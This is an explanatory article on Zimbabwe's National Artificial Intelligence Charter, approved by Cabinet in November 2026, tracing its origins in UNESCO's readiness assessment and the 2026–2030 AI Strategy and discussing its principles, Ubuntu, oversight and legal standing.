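# Zimbabwe's National Artificial Intelligence Charter

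## What did Zimbabwe's Cabinet approve in November 2026?

In November 2026, Zimbabwe's Cabinet approved the National Artificial Intelligence Charter (the Charter), which sets out ethical principles for developing and using artificial intelligence (AI) in the country and arrangements for oversight and complaints. The Charter supports the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026–2030 (the Strategy), which Cabinet approved in October 2025 and President Emmerson Mnangagwa launched on 13 March 2026.

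Cabinet's approval made the Charter government policy. To become an Act, the Charter would still need to go through several more steps, including passage by Parliament.

### The announcement

Zhemu Soda, the minister of information, publicity and broadcasting services, announced the approval. The fullest account in English outside Zimbabwe is Telecompaper's *Zimbabwean cabinet approves charter to establish ethical rules for AI*, a trade-press item that relies on The Herald, Zimbabwe's state-controlled daily. It reports that the Charter contains ethical rules, oversight mechanisms and a complaints process for developing and using AI. Telecompaper writes that the Charter "operationalises" the Strategy, meaning it turns the plan's general aims into working arrangements. According to the item, Soda said the Charter introduces binding commitments to keep AI human-centric, transparent and inclusive.

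The phrase "binding commitments" is Telecompaper's paraphrase of Soda, via The Herald, not a direct quotation. It could mean either that the government intends to keep the commitments or that a court could enforce them.

Other outlets described the document slightly differently. The Zimbabwe Mail's *Zimbabwe Cabinet Approves National Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2026) lists its contents as ethical principles, governance oversight and accountability. Whitehead (2026), in *Zimbabwe's Cabinet Approves National AI Charter*, called it a framework of ethical principles to guide the Strategy. All the accounts mention ethics, and two mention oversight, but they differ over whether the ethical part consists of "rules" or "principles". The difference matters because a rule specifies what a hospital or a bank must do in a given case (tell the patient that software read the scan, for instance),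 while a principle such as transparency leaves the hospital to work out what transparency requires. The agreement between the outlets is weak confirmation, since all of them were probably reporting a single government announcement.

The complaints process is the most concrete item on Telecompaper's list and potentially the most useful to an ordinary person. If a lender's software refuses someone a loan, the applicant might be able to write to the lender and receive a reply, or an outside body might examine the refusal and have the power to order the lender to reconsider. The protection could vary widely depending on who may complain, whether private companies as well as government offices must answer, which body decides, and what it can order.

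The phrase "oversight mechanisms" is similarly open to interpretation. According to a summary by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that keeps a database of national AI policies, the Strategy already proposes a National AI Council for strategic direction and an AI Strategy Implementation Office for daily coordination and monitoring. The Charter may rely on these bodies for oversight or add to them.

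The Charter's text would settle most of this, but neither it nor the official statement on the Cabinet meeting that approved it had been found by early December 2026. The government may have published both, since new official documents can take months to appear in web searches. What is known about the Charter therefore comes from press reports of the November announcement and a description the responsible minister gave in June. Anything more specific about its contents is inferred from the Strategy.

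### The date of the approval

The Zimbabwe Mail published the earliest report found, shortly after 4 p.m. Harare time on Tuesday 17 November 2026. The approval therefore came no later than that day, but the publication date doesn't show which day Cabinet met.

The dates of other Cabinet decisions suggest that it usually meets on Tuesdays. It approved the Strategy on Tuesday 14 October 2025, and news of another decision came out on Tuesday 28 July 2026. In the week before the Charter story, allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026), dated Wednesday 11 November, reported that Soda had announced a new anti-corruption strategy at a post-Cabinet briefing. If Cabinet kept to Tuesdays, it approved the Charter on 17 November or at an earlier meeting, such as that of 10 November. 17 November is more likely, because a daily news outlet probably wouldn't have waited a week to report the decision, but the evidence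 only establishes that Cabinet approved the Charter by that date.

### What Cabinet can decide

Under Zimbabwe's Constitution, Cabinet consists of the President, the Vice-Presidents and the ministers the President appoints to it. It directs the work of government, develops national policy and prepares legislation for Parliament. It meets in private, and the information minister usually briefs the public on its decisions afterwards, which is why Soda announced the Charter although another minister is responsible for AI.

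Cabinet's approval of the Strategy is an example of the usual procedure. *Post-Cabinet Press Briefing* (2025), the official statement as reproduced by the Zimbabwean legal information group Veritas, records that Mnangagwa chaired the thirty-first Cabinet meeting of that year and that Cabinet "considered and approved" the Strategy as part of the country's wider information technology policy. Soda's predecessor, Jenfan Muswere, presented the briefing. The Herald printed it at length the next day under a headline about tourism, *Zim recognised by Forbes as the world's best must-visit destination for 2025*, although the Strategy was the first item of business.

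Such a decision has real force inside the government because ministries answer to Cabinet, which can tell them to change how they work without asking Parliament first. The Charter has already led to such changes. In *Zimbabwe Orders Every Ministry to Appoint AI Officer*, Whitehead (2026) reported on 4 December that each ministry and agency now has to name an AI liaison officer and write a plan for putting the Charter into practice.

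Cabinet cannot make a statute, a law that Parliament passes, the President signs, and the courts enforce against anyone it covers. *Strategy Without Statute*, an African Law Matters essay on the Strategy, cites sections 116 and 117(1) of the Constitution, which give the power to make law to the Legislature, made up of Parliament and the President acting together. On this reading, Cabinet approval only sets the direction of policy.

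Cabinet also approves Bills, which are drafts of statutes. In July 2026 it approved the Municipal Police and Courts Bill, which would let municipal police arrest people who break local by-laws and would set up municipal courts. The Zimbabwean's *Cabinet Approves Bill Giving Municipal Police Powers To Arrest* (2026) reports that the justice minister, Ziyambi Ziyambi, presented it as chairman of Cabinet's committee on legislation. The approval did not itself give municipal police the power to arrest, because Parliament still had to pass the Bill and the President had to sign it. Cabinet's approval is a step towards making a Bill law, but a charter or strategy cannot become law unless the government later writes its contents into a Bill or into regulations that an existing statute allows a minister to make.

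### Strategy and charter

A national strategy is a government's plan for what it wants to achieve over a period and which programmes and offices it will use. Zimbabwe's AI Strategy is 73 pages long and has six "pillars", or fields of work, and three phases up to 2030. The Zimbabwean branch of the Media Institute of Southern Africa, a press-freedom organisation, points out in The Standard's *Implications of Zim's National AI Strategy on freedom of expression* that such a document lacks direct legal force.

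*Strategy without statute*, the Business Times version of the African Law Matters essay, notes that the AI bodies the Strategy proposes exist only in a Cabinet document. The government can appoint people to a council on that basis, but it would ordinarily need a statute to give the council power to fine a company or demand its records.

"Charter" is a looser word. It generally means a formal statement of principles, rights or commitments, and its legal weight depends on who adopted it and how. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights is a treaty, which binds the states that have ratified it. A government office's service charter is a promise about waiting times and courtesy, and the public usually cannot enforce it in court. The title of Zimbabwe's Charter therefore does not show its legal standing. How it was adopted is better evidence, and the only step reported so far is a Cabinet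 decision.

At the Strategy's launch, President Mnangagwa had called for a robust legal and ethical framework for AI, according to UN Zimbabwe's *Zimbabwe Unveils 2026–2030 AI Strategy to Advance Inclusive Digital Transformation*. Cabinet could supply the ethical part by approving a charter, but it needs Parliament to pass new legislation.

### The ICT ministry and POTRAZ

The minister responsible for AI is Tatenda Mavetera, who heads the Ministry of Information Communication Technology, Postal and Courier Services (the ICT ministry). Her ministry makes policy on telecommunications, the internet, digital services and the post, while Soda's similarly named ministry deals with the media and government publicity. The ICT ministry developed the Strategy in consultation with others, as iAfrica reported at the launch, and leads its execution. A copy of the Strategy in the StratML collection, which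 converts public plans into a standard machine-readable format, lists among the people and bodies concerned the deputy minister, Dingumuzi Phuti, the permanent secretary (the ministry's most senior civil servant), Beaullah Chirume, and the Office of the President and Cabinet.

The ministry makes policy, while a separate public body, the Postal and Telecommunications Regulatory Authority of Zimbabwe (POTRAZ), licenses and supervises telephone, internet and postal companies. POTRAZ is also the country's data protection authority under the Cyber and Data Protection Act, which governs how organisations collect and use information about people. This second role involves POTRAZ in AI, because software that scores borrowers or recognises faces uses personal data.

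Unlike the bodies that the Strategy proposes, POTRAZ already exists and has powers set by statute. According to Business Times, the Strategy would also place a scheme for testing new AI systems under POTRAZ. POTRAZ would be an obvious place to send complaints under the Charter, at least those involving personal data, but this is a guess based on its present duties.

### From "finalised" to approved

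On Wednesday 3 June 2026, months before Cabinet's November decision, Mavetera told a breakfast meeting on the Strategy in Harare that the Charter's text was complete. Chuma covered the meeting for the state broadcaster ZBC in *National AI Charter set for rollout as Government accelerates digital transformation*. The minister listed the Charter's completion among the main achievements since the Strategy's launch in March and said, on colleagues' assurance, that "it will be launched within the next two weeks", or by 17 June.

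Mavetera also gave the only ministerial description of the Charter that is available as a direct quotation, calling it the "foundational values-based framework" underlying the Strategy's implementation. The minister said that the Charter gives guidance on the ethical, transparent, inclusive and accountable development and deployment of AI. The minister added that it is consistent with the Constitution, the government's economic plan (National Development Strategy 2), and the assessments of the country's readiness for AI on which the Strategy drew.

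Mavetera's description is softer than the November reports. She spoke of values and guidance, while Soda, as paraphrased, spoke of binding commitments. The reports also mention a complaints process, which is absent from Mavetera's quoted remarks. The government may have strengthened the text between June and November or, just as possibly, the two ministers stressed different parts of the same text, since Mavetera also mentioned accountability and Chuma described the document as a framework for governance as well as ethics. The only way to tell would be to compare the June and November versions.

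News of Cabinet's approval came more than five months after Mavetera's announcement. No explanation for the interval is known. The order of events suggests that "finalised" in June meant officials had finished the text but Cabinet had not yet approved it.

Approval is also separate from the launch that Mavetera promised. Cabinet approved the Strategy five months before its public launch.

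## Where did the Charter come from, and what strategy does it serve?

The Charter's history begins in November 2021, when Zimbabwe and the other member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The Recommendation sets out principles and advises governments on applying them, but each country has to write its own laws and programmes. Zimbabwe first assessed how ready it was for AI, then wrote the Strategy, and then the Charter.

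### UNESCO's readiness assessment

UNESCO's review, the Readiness Assessment Methodology, is a long questionnaire about a country's laws, culture, education and science, economy, and technical infrastructure. Some answers are figures, such as the share of people who use the internet, and others are descriptions, such as what the country's data protection law covers. Researchers gather the answers, officials and outside experts check the draft, and the final report recommends what the government should do next. Chingwere reported in *Nation selected to pilot UNESCO AI recommendation* that UNESCO had selected and sponsored Zimbabwe as one of six African countries to pilot the Recommendation with this tool.

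The report is meant to lead to a national plan. Namibia went through the same exercise. *African Strategies for Tapping into Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, describes Namibia's report as the foundation for a future strategy.

Officials and UN representatives discussed the assessment at a validation workshop in Harare. Bulawayo24's *Zimbabwe govt to regulate AI use* doesn't date the workshop, but it was probably in the first half of 2025. There, Beaullah Chirume, the ICT ministry's permanent secretary, mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that became widely known in January 2025. She warned that such applications had exposed Zimbabweans to "possible vulnerabilities online".

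Chirume was more confident in June 2025, at a UNESCO forum on AI ethics. Makonese, in *Zim among six African nations piloting UNESCO AI ethics tool*, quotes the permanent secretary on the subjects of the assessment in turn. On law, he cited the Cyber and Data Protection Act and the Consumer Protection Act. On science and education, he cited universities, innovation hubs and young graduates who could build tools suited to local conditions. On infrastructure, he said Zimbabwe still needed connections fast enough for AI in every area.

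The assessment report, published in July 2025, concluded that Zimbabwe needed a comprehensive national strategy to get the full benefit of AI, according to *Zimbabwe Partners with UNESCO on AI Strategy* (Kassouwi, 2026). The strategy would have to deal with a shortage of finance, weak technical infrastructure, and gaps in research capacity worsened by the emigration of skilled people. It would also have to deal with "foreign dominance and cultural imposition" and the loss of human autonomy.

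Foreign dominance of AI also has practical effects. Msonza (2025), in *State of Internet Freedom in Africa 2025*, a study for the digital-rights organisation CIPESA, points out that most AI products default to English and were trained on data with little Shona or Ndebele, Zimbabwe's two most widely spoken languages. Civil society groups and media scholars reported that automated moderation tools mistook slang and satire in these languages for forbidden content.

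Figures from outside the assessment show the size of the infrastructure problem. Kassouwi notes that Zimbabwe ranked 149th of 193 countries in the UN's 2024 E-Government Development Index, which compares countries' capacity to provide public services online. Its score was 0.4481 out of 1, against a world average of 0.6382. Msonza puts the number of internet users in January 2025 at about 6.45 million, or 38.4% of the population. Mobile connections equalled 90.6% of the population, although one person can hold several. Most of those connections were 3G or better, so Msonza identifies price and quality as the main limits on use.

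### From assessment to launch

Cabinet took up the assessment report in June 2025, but accounts of its decision differ. Made writes in *Govt unveils national AI strategy* that Cabinet approved the report, and The Herald's *Cabinet approves National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* uses the word "endorsed". Both articles date from October. Chingwere's article, evidently about the same decision, quotes Jenfan Muswere, then information minister, as saying that Cabinet had "considered and noted" the report, which does not necessarily mean that it accepted the recommendations. The minister's own words are the better evidence, but the difference had little practical effect because the government went on to write the strategy that the report recommended.

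TechAfrica News' *UNESCO Backs Zimbabwe’s Development of National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) reports that in July, Chirume met UNESCO's director-general, Audrey Azoulay, during an international conference at Victoria Falls and secured the agency's support for the Strategy. Msonza writes that Chirume described a draft as nearly complete that month. The drafters must therefore have started before UNESCO's report came out. They may also have had older material, since The Herald had announced the completion of a national AI policy framework in October 2024.

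The public consultations came after this draft. Chirume planned a meeting of local AI experts for early August, and wider sessions followed in Harare on 28 August, Bulawayo on 9 September and Masvingo on 11 September. *UNESCO Commits to Supporting Zimbabwe’s National AI Strategy Implementation* (Siziba, 2025) calls the Bulawayo session the "Third Consultation", presumably counting the experts' meeting as the first. At that session, UNESCO's representative promised help from across the UN system, with the World Health Organization advising on health and UNICEF on children.

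Cabinet approved the Strategy on 14 October, 33 days after the Masvingo session, which left enough time to correct a draft but probably not to change its basic approach.

The range of people who took part is also unclear. The OECD's *Zimbabwe National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026–2030* (2026) lists civil society and Zimbabweans abroad among the participants, along with government, universities and business. The StratML version of the Government of Zimbabwe's *Zimbabwe National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists dozens of participants, including Parliament, the Reserve Bank, eleven universities, and bankers' and mine owners' associations, but no civil society organisation. ChatGPT produced that version from the original, so the list may be incomplete. Msonza found that the government had not consulted most digital-rights groups on the earlier policy framework. Magaya, in the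 Business Times essay *Strategy without statute*, calls the 2025 process relatively open by Zimbabwean standards, but doubts that it reached far beyond the cities or included the people automated decisions would affect most.

President Mnangagwa launched the Strategy on 13 March 2026 at the new Parliament building in Mount Hampden, outside Harare. Edward Kallon, the UN's resident coordinator in Zimbabwe, stood beside him. According to UN Zimbabwe, the President said the country's approach to AI had to be "home-grown, inclusive and anchored in our national values, interests and aspirations".

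### Aims, pillars and sectors

The Strategy's main economic aim is to move Zimbabwe from an economy based on natural resources to one based on knowledge. The Herald lists economic sovereignty and a narrower gap between town and countryside among the Strategy's other goals. iAfrica reports that it also aims to make Zimbabwe a regional centre for AI in southern Africa. The emphasis on sovereignty matches the assessment's warning about foreign dominance.

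The government divided the work into six pillars. The table lists one commitment under each. The adoption commitment comes from the President's launch speech, and the others from Magaya's reading of the document.

| Pillar | A commitment under it |
|---|---|
| Talent and capacity development | Presidential AI Scholarships |
| Infrastructure and computational sovereignty | Data centres of the Tier IV standard |
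| Adoption and service transformation | Health projects that use data to anticipate outbreaks of disease |
| Governance, ethics and regulation | A National Digital Regulatory Committee within POTRAZ |
| Research, development and innovation | Joint innovation laboratories |
| International collaboration and diplomacy | Participation in the AI initiatives of the UN, the African Union and the Southern African Development Community |

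"Computational sovereignty" means that the country controls the computers and data its AI systems depend on, so that it relies less on foreign companies. Tier IV is the highest grade in a widely used classification of data centres, given to centres with enough spare equipment to keep running when any single part fails. Magaya estimates that such a centre typically costs tens of millions of US dollars, not counting staff or electricity.

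Some of the commitments are much harder to meet than others. Zimbabwe can take part in international initiatives mainly by sending delegates, but under the talent pillar the government plans to bring AI literacy to primary schools by the end of 2026. That requires teachers who understand the subject, and the country has been short of teachers for more than a decade. About seven months before the deadline, Magaya concluded that the plan was unrealistic given the numbers.

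Magaya lists twelve target sectors for the Strategy and the OECD lists eleven. Nine appear on both lists: agriculture, mining, healthcare, education, finance, transport, public services, the environment, and defence and security. Magaya adds tourism, small businesses and public administration, while the OECD adds manufacturing and energy. Either list covers most of the economy, and Magaya objects that the Strategy does not set an order for tackling the sectors. The President gave a rough indication of the order at the launch by announcing projects in farming, health, mining, public services and the detection of corruption.

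### Three phases, two timetables

According to Magaya, the government has set aside 2025 and 2026 for Foundation Building, the next two years for Scaling Core Applications, and 2029 and 2030 for Ecosystem Maturation and Leadership. The first phase therefore began before Cabinet approved the Strategy, and a year before the period in the Strategy's title. It roughly coincides with the first phase of the African Union's AI strategy, which may explain the early start.

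iAfrica reports a faster schedule. It has a foundation "sprint" in the first 100 days of 2026, an 18-month period for building core infrastructure and starting the main programmes, and expansion from then until 2030. On this schedule the sprint would have ended on 10 April, four weeks after the launch, and the building period would end around October 2027.

Both timetables may come from the Strategy, with the shorter one serving as a work plan within the longer one. But if the foundations were due within 100 days, anything unfinished by the summer of 2026 was late, whereas under Magaya's dates the government has until the end of the year. The two-year phases are probably more reliable, since Magaya read the full document twice and gives each phase's title.

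### The five flagship initiatives

Pages 40 and 41 of the Strategy describe five "flagship initiatives", which are separate from the sector projects that the President announced. *Unpacking the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, by Evans Sagomba, an AI ethics lecturer and columnist for The Herald, explains them in the most detail. Sagomba writes as a supporter, and many of the examples are Sagomba's own, so they illustrate what the initiatives might do and are not official plans.

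The Zimbabwe AI Grand Challenge is an annual competition. The government sets a national problem, entrants propose AI solutions, and the best receive money, mentoring and publicity. Sagomba imagines schoolchildren and farmers competing alongside start-ups, perhaps with a tool that predicts drought or an app in Shona or Ndebele. According to Techsoma Africa, the ICT ministry launched the competition at a public event in Harare, with food security as its first subject.

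A related event was due to run in the eastern city of Mutare from 27 July to 1 August 2026. NewsDay's *Transitioning AI strategy to AI impact*, published beforehand, explains that teams from different disciplines would build prototypes for priority sectors and that organisers would trial selected ones. The trials matter most because a prototype built in six days is far from a service that a clinic or a farmer can rely on.

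The Innovation Crucible is a regulatory sandbox, an arrangement that Britain's financial regulator popularised in 2016. *Zim AI strategy* (Tendai, 2026) defines it as a supervised environment in which innovators test AI products in real conditions "without being immediately subject to all regulatory requirements". A company with a new app for diagnosing malaria, to take Sagomba's example, could try it on patients under supervision and correct its faults before offering it nationally. The regulator would learn how the product behaves before deciding which rules it needs.

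POTRAZ is to run the sandbox, and iAfrica expects the first group to be five to seven financial technology and telecommunications companies. Financial companies may also answer to the Reserve Bank, so POTRAZ would probably need the bank's agreement to relax the rules on, say, a lending app. People who use a product on trial in a sandbox also have less protection than the full rules would give them. Sagomba says ethical and legal safeguards would apply during the tests.

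The Mugove Fund is meant to supply capital. "Mugove" is Shona for a share, and the Strategy pairs it with the Ndebele equivalent, "Isabelo". iAfrica describes a co-investment fund, in which the government invests in certified AI start-ups alongside private investors. This spreads the risk and gives the state some assurance that someone else has examined the business, but a start-up with no private backer might receive nothing. Sagomba expects the fund to support research and community initiatives too, such as an app that helps rural women get very small loans. Private investors may see little profit in such a project, so it would probably need a grant or some other exception to the co-investment rule.

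Project Pangolin, the national AI and data platform, would give Zimbabwean researchers and developers computing power and large collections of local data, both of which they often lack. The OECD's summary lists data silos, or records that separate offices hold and do not share, among the weaknesses the Strategy is supposed to correct. Sagomba expects the platform to combine health records, farming statistics and education data, so that hospitals could predict outbreaks and farmers could get better forecasts. ITWeb Africa's *Zimbabwe unveils five-year strategy for AI innovation* reports that the government will introduce the platform gradually.

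Sagomba also argues that the platform would protect privacy by keeping the data under Zimbabwean control. That would limit what foreign companies can do with the data. But a central store of health records makes misuse easier as well as research, and privacy also depends on who inside Zimbabwe may see the data and for what purpose.

The literacy campaign, Nzwisiso.ai, is named after a Shona word for understanding and is supposed to reach 60% of adults by 2030. Fewer than four in ten Zimbabweans were online in early 2025, so a campaign on the internet alone would almost certainly miss that target. Sagomba describes one that also uses radio, television, schools and community meetings. It would teach people what AI can do, how the law should protect their data and how to raise concerns. The campaign could matter a good deal to the Charter, because a complaints process is of little use to people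 who do not know that software made a decision about them.

Sagomba presents the five schemes as links in a chain. The competition produces ideas, Project Pangolin provides data for developing them, the sandbox tests them, the fund pays for them and the campaign explains them to the public. The design is sensible, but a delay in one scheme holds up the others. For instance, a prize-winning crop forecast cannot be developed much further without good farming data.

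### Why the government wanted a separate charter

The Strategy's fourth pillar already covers ethics, and it takes Ubuntu, the southern African tradition that understands a person through relations with others, as its moral basis. The closest to an official reason for a second document is a remark that ICT minister Mavetera made in June, reported by Chuma, that the Charter is the values-based framework that underlies the Strategy. Mavetera did not say why the Strategy could not provide that framework.

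The most likely reason is that the two documents serve different purposes. The Strategy is mostly a list of things for the government to build, fund or teach by 2030. It gives little guidance to a hospital manager deciding whether to buy diagnostic software, or to a programmer choosing training data. Magaya similarly criticises the Strategy's ethics, describing Ubuntu as a framework of values that the government has not yet turned into working rules. Telecompaper writes that the Charter "operationalises" the Strategy, which suggests that the government wanted to close this gap.

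Outside pressure may also have influenced the Charter. At the launch in March, Kallon called for impact assessments of high-risk systems, independent oversight, and accessible ways for people to seek redress. The Charter, as reported in November, includes oversight mechanisms and a complaints process. No minister has publicly credited Kallon's speech, and UNESCO's Recommendation had included similar proposals since 2021. The government could have drawn on either or arrived at these measures independently.

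The Strategy may not have called for a charter. iAfrica mentions a "Zimbabwe AI Governance, Ethics and Regulatory Framework" that would require developers to design AI systems for social cohesion and collective well-being. The Charter could be that framework under a new name, or one part of it. However, the OECD gives almost the same phrase as the title of the whole fourth pillar, so the phrase may not refer to a separate document.

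The Charter came after much of what it is supposed to support. The ICT ministry had launched the Grand Challenge by early June, months before Cabinet approved the Charter. By November, only weeks remained of the two years set aside for Foundation Building.

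## What do the Charter's principles ask of those who build and use AI?

According to ministers and press reports, the Charter is meant to keep AI human-centric, ethical, transparent, inclusive and accountable. None of these accounts explains what a software developer, a bank or a government office must do to comply. The Strategy is more specific, with plans for bias tests, accessibility standards, impact assessments and public reporting, so it is the best available guide to what the Charter's principles might mean in practice.

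### The two lists

The five words reported for the Charter's principles come from Telecompaper's paraphrase of information minister Soda's announcement, Chuma's quotes from ICT minister Mavetera's remarks in June, and The Zimbabwe Mail. Either minister's list may be incomplete.

The press-freedom organisation MISA Zimbabwe lists the Strategy's eight guiding principles in *Implications of Zimbabwe’s National AI Strategy on Freedom of Expression* (2026). The table sets them beside the words reported for the Charter.

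| The Strategy's principle | Reported for the Charter |
|---|---|
| 1. Human-centric and ethical AI | Human-centric (Soda); ethical (Mavetera) |
| 2. Transparency and data sovereignty | Transparent (both ministers) |
| 3. Safety and data security | No report |
| 4. Inclusivity and non-discrimination | Inclusive (both ministers) |
| 5. Availability and accessibility | No report |
| 6. Collaboration and cooperation | No report |
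| 7. Innovation and co-creation | No report |
| 8. A local-first, developmental-centric approach | No report |
| Not among the eight | Accountable (Mavetera, The Zimbabwe Mail) |

The Charter may well cover the subjects marked "no report", just as the Strategy covers subjects outside its eight headings. The OECD's summary, *Zimbabwe National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026–2030*, includes two of these, accountability and privacy, among the Strategy's ethical commitments.

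The second principle combines transparency and data sovereignty, which can conflict. Transparency means letting people outside an organisation see how its system works, while data sovereignty means keeping Zimbabwean data under Zimbabwean control. If a foreign university asked a Zimbabwean hospital to let it test a diagnostic tool on patients' records, the hospital would have to weigh transparency against keeping control of the data. It could let the researchers run their tests on the hospital's computers without copying anything, but no published account specifies which should take priority when such a compromise isn't possible.

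### When a person must decide

"Human-centric" usually means that AI should serve people's interests and that people should stay in charge of important decisions. At the Strategy's launch, President Mnangagwa connected the term with fairness and the dignity of all Zimbabweans, according to UN Zimbabwe.

People can stay in charge of AI in several ways. A doctor might make every diagnosis and treat the software's suggestion as a second opinion. A bank might let software make decisions and have an employee review one only if a customer objects. A bus company might let software set its timetable and check the overall results once a month. The doctor's approach is the safest and most expensive, and it would be excessive for a timetable.

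Neither minister's description specifies which arrangement the Charter requires for which decisions. One way to settle this is to sort AI systems by risk and set stricter duties for the more dangerous ones. The Strategy favours this approach, but the government has not yet written such risk levels into legislation, as Magaya points out in the longer version of the African Law Matters essay.

The quality of human review matters too. MISA Zimbabwe's *Legislative and Regulatory Reform in Zimbabwe's Digital Sector* (2026) lists "meaningful human review" among the issues that data protection law still needs to address. An official who approves 300 recommendations in a morning does so without really judging them. To review a decision meaningfully, the official would need enough time, access to the facts of the case and the authority to overrule the software.

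### What to disclose, and to whom

Transparency requires different information for different people. Someone affected by a decision needs to know that software played a part, what the main reasons were and how to object. The public needs to know which systems the government uses and how often they make mistakes. An auditor needs the data, the test results and probably the software itself.

The OECD's summary describes the Strategy's public dashboards and annual reviews as ways to monitor the Strategy's own progress. A parent might therefore be able to see from them how many schools use AI teaching tools, but not why the software put their child in a remedial class.

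*Unpacking National Artificial Strategy*, a newspaper column by Sagomba, discusses pages 36 to 38 of the Strategy. Those pages describe "cross-cutting enablers", or conditions that AI needs in every sector, including public education, transparent reporting and ways to raise grievances. Sagomba imagines a parent in Mutare whose child's school introduces AI, and says the parent must be able to ask questions and get clear answers. The column does not say whether the school would have to tell the parent about the software. Magaya recommends a statutory right to be notified of automated decisions, which could fill this gap.

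Language is another obstacle. MISA Zimbabwe notes that Shona, Ndebele and the country's other local languages have few established terms for AI tools and processes. A school could give every parent an accurate notice in technical English, and most might learn little from it. The available accounts also do not specify how much private companies must disclose, or whether they may withhold information as a trade secret.

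### Who checks for bias

The inclusion principle has the most detailed practical requirements. Sagomba reports that Zimbabwe plans to require bias testing, accessibility standards and gender equality measures. Sagomba's example of bias is lending software that discriminates against women, rural people or people with disabilities because it was trained on records that reflect old prejudices.

A bias test compares a system's results for different groups. Someone has to choose the groups, the kind of error to measure and the size of difference that counts as a failure. Sagomba's account doesn't say who makes these choices or who runs the test. The developer knows the system best but has an interest in passing. The organisation buying the system knows its own customers or patients but may lack the skills to test it. A university or regulator would be more independent, but it would need funding,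 and the developer would have to hand over what the testers needed.

Language affects inclusion as well as transparency. Zimbabwe's Constitution recognises sixteen official languages, but Khabo's opinion piece *Digital Ubuntu* argues that only Shona and Northern Ndebele among the indigenous languages have a reasonable amount of online text for training AI. Languages such as Tonga, Kalanga and Venda have much less. Khabo otherwise praises the Strategy but finds no specific plan in it for collecting data in these languages. Khabo cites research in which developers train a model on related Bantu languages and then adapt it with as little as 500 hours of good recordings in the target language, and suggests paying universities from the Mugove Fund to make the recordings.

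### Who answers for mistakes

An AI system often involves several parties. One company trains the model, another builds a product with it, a ministry buys the product and a local official acts on its output. When the result is wrong, each can blame another. Accountability therefore requires deciding in advance who must explain a decision, who must correct it and who must pay for any damage.

In the version for African Law Matters, Magaya proposes that every institution using AI should name the people responsible for explaining the decisions it makes with AI. Whitehead reported that ministries and agencies now have to appoint AI liaison officers, who could take on this duty in government. Their title suggests a coordinating role, though, and an officer who cannot suspend a faulty system can only pass on the complaint. The order as reported applies to public bodies, so it doesn't establish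 who would be accountable for a private hospital's software.

Sagomba describes oversight at several levels, from community councils to national agencies and parliamentary committees. A community council might notice long before a national agency that a rainfall app gives bad advice in one village. The Charter's complaints process matters partly because the council would need somewhere to report the problem.

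### The remaining principles

The other principles in the Strategy combine public protection with economic aims. Safety and data security would require developers to test systems for dangerous failures and protect the records they use. Availability would favour services that work on cheap phones and slow connections. Collaboration and co-creation would involve users in designing a system, while they can still change it.

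The local-first principle is mainly about development policy. Sagomba connects data sovereignty with secure data centres in Zimbabwe and models trained in local languages. The principle would conflict with safety if a clinic had to choose between a Zimbabwean diagnostic tool and a foreign one that misses fewer cases, and the list does not rank the two principles.

Sagomba also reports two kinds of assessment that don't appear in the eight headings. An environmental impact assessment would measure the carbon footprint of any large-scale deployment, such as a new data centre, before it went ahead. A cultural impact assessment would consider whether a system strengthens or weakens social cohesion. Social cohesion is harder to measure than carbon emissions, and the result of a cultural assessment would depend heavily on who carried it out.

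### Ubuntu

"Ubuntu" means roughly "humanity" or "humaneness" in the Nguni languages of southern Africa, including Ndebele. The Shona word is "hunhu". Its best-known summary in English, "I am because we are", comes from a passage that the Kenyan philosopher John Mbiti published in 1969. In this view, people become who they are through their relations with others, and should therefore act in ways that sustain those relations.

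Stanlake and Tommie Marie Samkange gave an early written account of Ubuntu as a political philosophy in *Hunhuism or Ubuntuism*, published in 1980, the year of Zimbabwe's independence. Two of their maxims are that one should choose another person's life over wealth, and that a ruler's power comes from the will of the people. In a 2007 article, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz tried to turn Ubuntu into a general test of right action. He proposed that an act is right to the extent that it produces harmony and reduces discord, where harmony means that people identify with one another and act with goodwill.

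The Strategy uses Ubuntu to emphasise human dignity, collective responsibility and social cohesion, according to MISA Zimbabwe. Most lists of principles based on individual rights also include dignity. Collective responsibility and social cohesion add to such lists because AI can damage a community without clearly violating anyone's rights. Suppose a farming app gives every farmer in a village good advice, and the government then stops sending the adviser whose visits used to bring the farmers together. Each farmer has consented to the app and benefits from it, but the village has lost an occasion on which people shared seed, labour and news. Reviewers could easily miss this loss if they considered only individual rights, but they would have to consider it if they applied Ubuntu.

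The emphasis on cohesion also creates a risk that officials could treat a person who objects to a system as a threat to harmony. Metz's version of Ubuntu offers some protection, since people who conform out of fear are not showing goodwill, but the Strategy does not necessarily use Ubuntu in Metz's sense.

Magaya raises a more practical objection, asking "What is the Ubuntu remedy?" when software rejects a job applicant without giving a reason. It might be an explanation, a review by a person, community participation in designing the software, or all of these. The Strategy does not specify which, so the applicant can appeal to Ubuntu as a value but has no procedure to follow.

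Magaya also gives the best reply, that Parliament could write rights to an explanation and to human review into law and base them on Ubuntu's idea that people are answerable to one another. Dignity and fairness don't specify procedures either, and legislatures elsewhere have had to add them. The objection is therefore a good one against the Strategy as it stands but weaker against Ubuntu.

For the reply to succeed fully, Ubuntu should make some difference to the procedure. Otherwise Zimbabwe could adopt the same rights without mentioning it. Magaya associates Ubuntu with restorative justice, which aims to repair the harm a wrong has done to people and their relationships. An employer following that idea might explain a rejection in person instead of by form letter. After finding an error in one application, it might also look for other applicants harmed by the same error, including those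 who never complained. These steps would add to an individual right of appeal, but no report suggests that the Charter contains them.

### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the ethics of AI has ten principles:

- proportionality and doing no harm
- safety and security
- fairness and non-discrimination
- sustainability
- privacy and data protection
- human oversight and determination
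- transparency and explainability
- responsibility and accountability
- awareness and literacy
- governance that adapts and involves many parties

Most of these principles have a counterpart in the Strategy. For example, its planned environmental assessments correspond to sustainability, and the Nzwisiso.ai campaign corresponds to literacy. Data sovereignty is more prominent in the Strategy. The local-first principle has no direct equivalent among UNESCO's ten.

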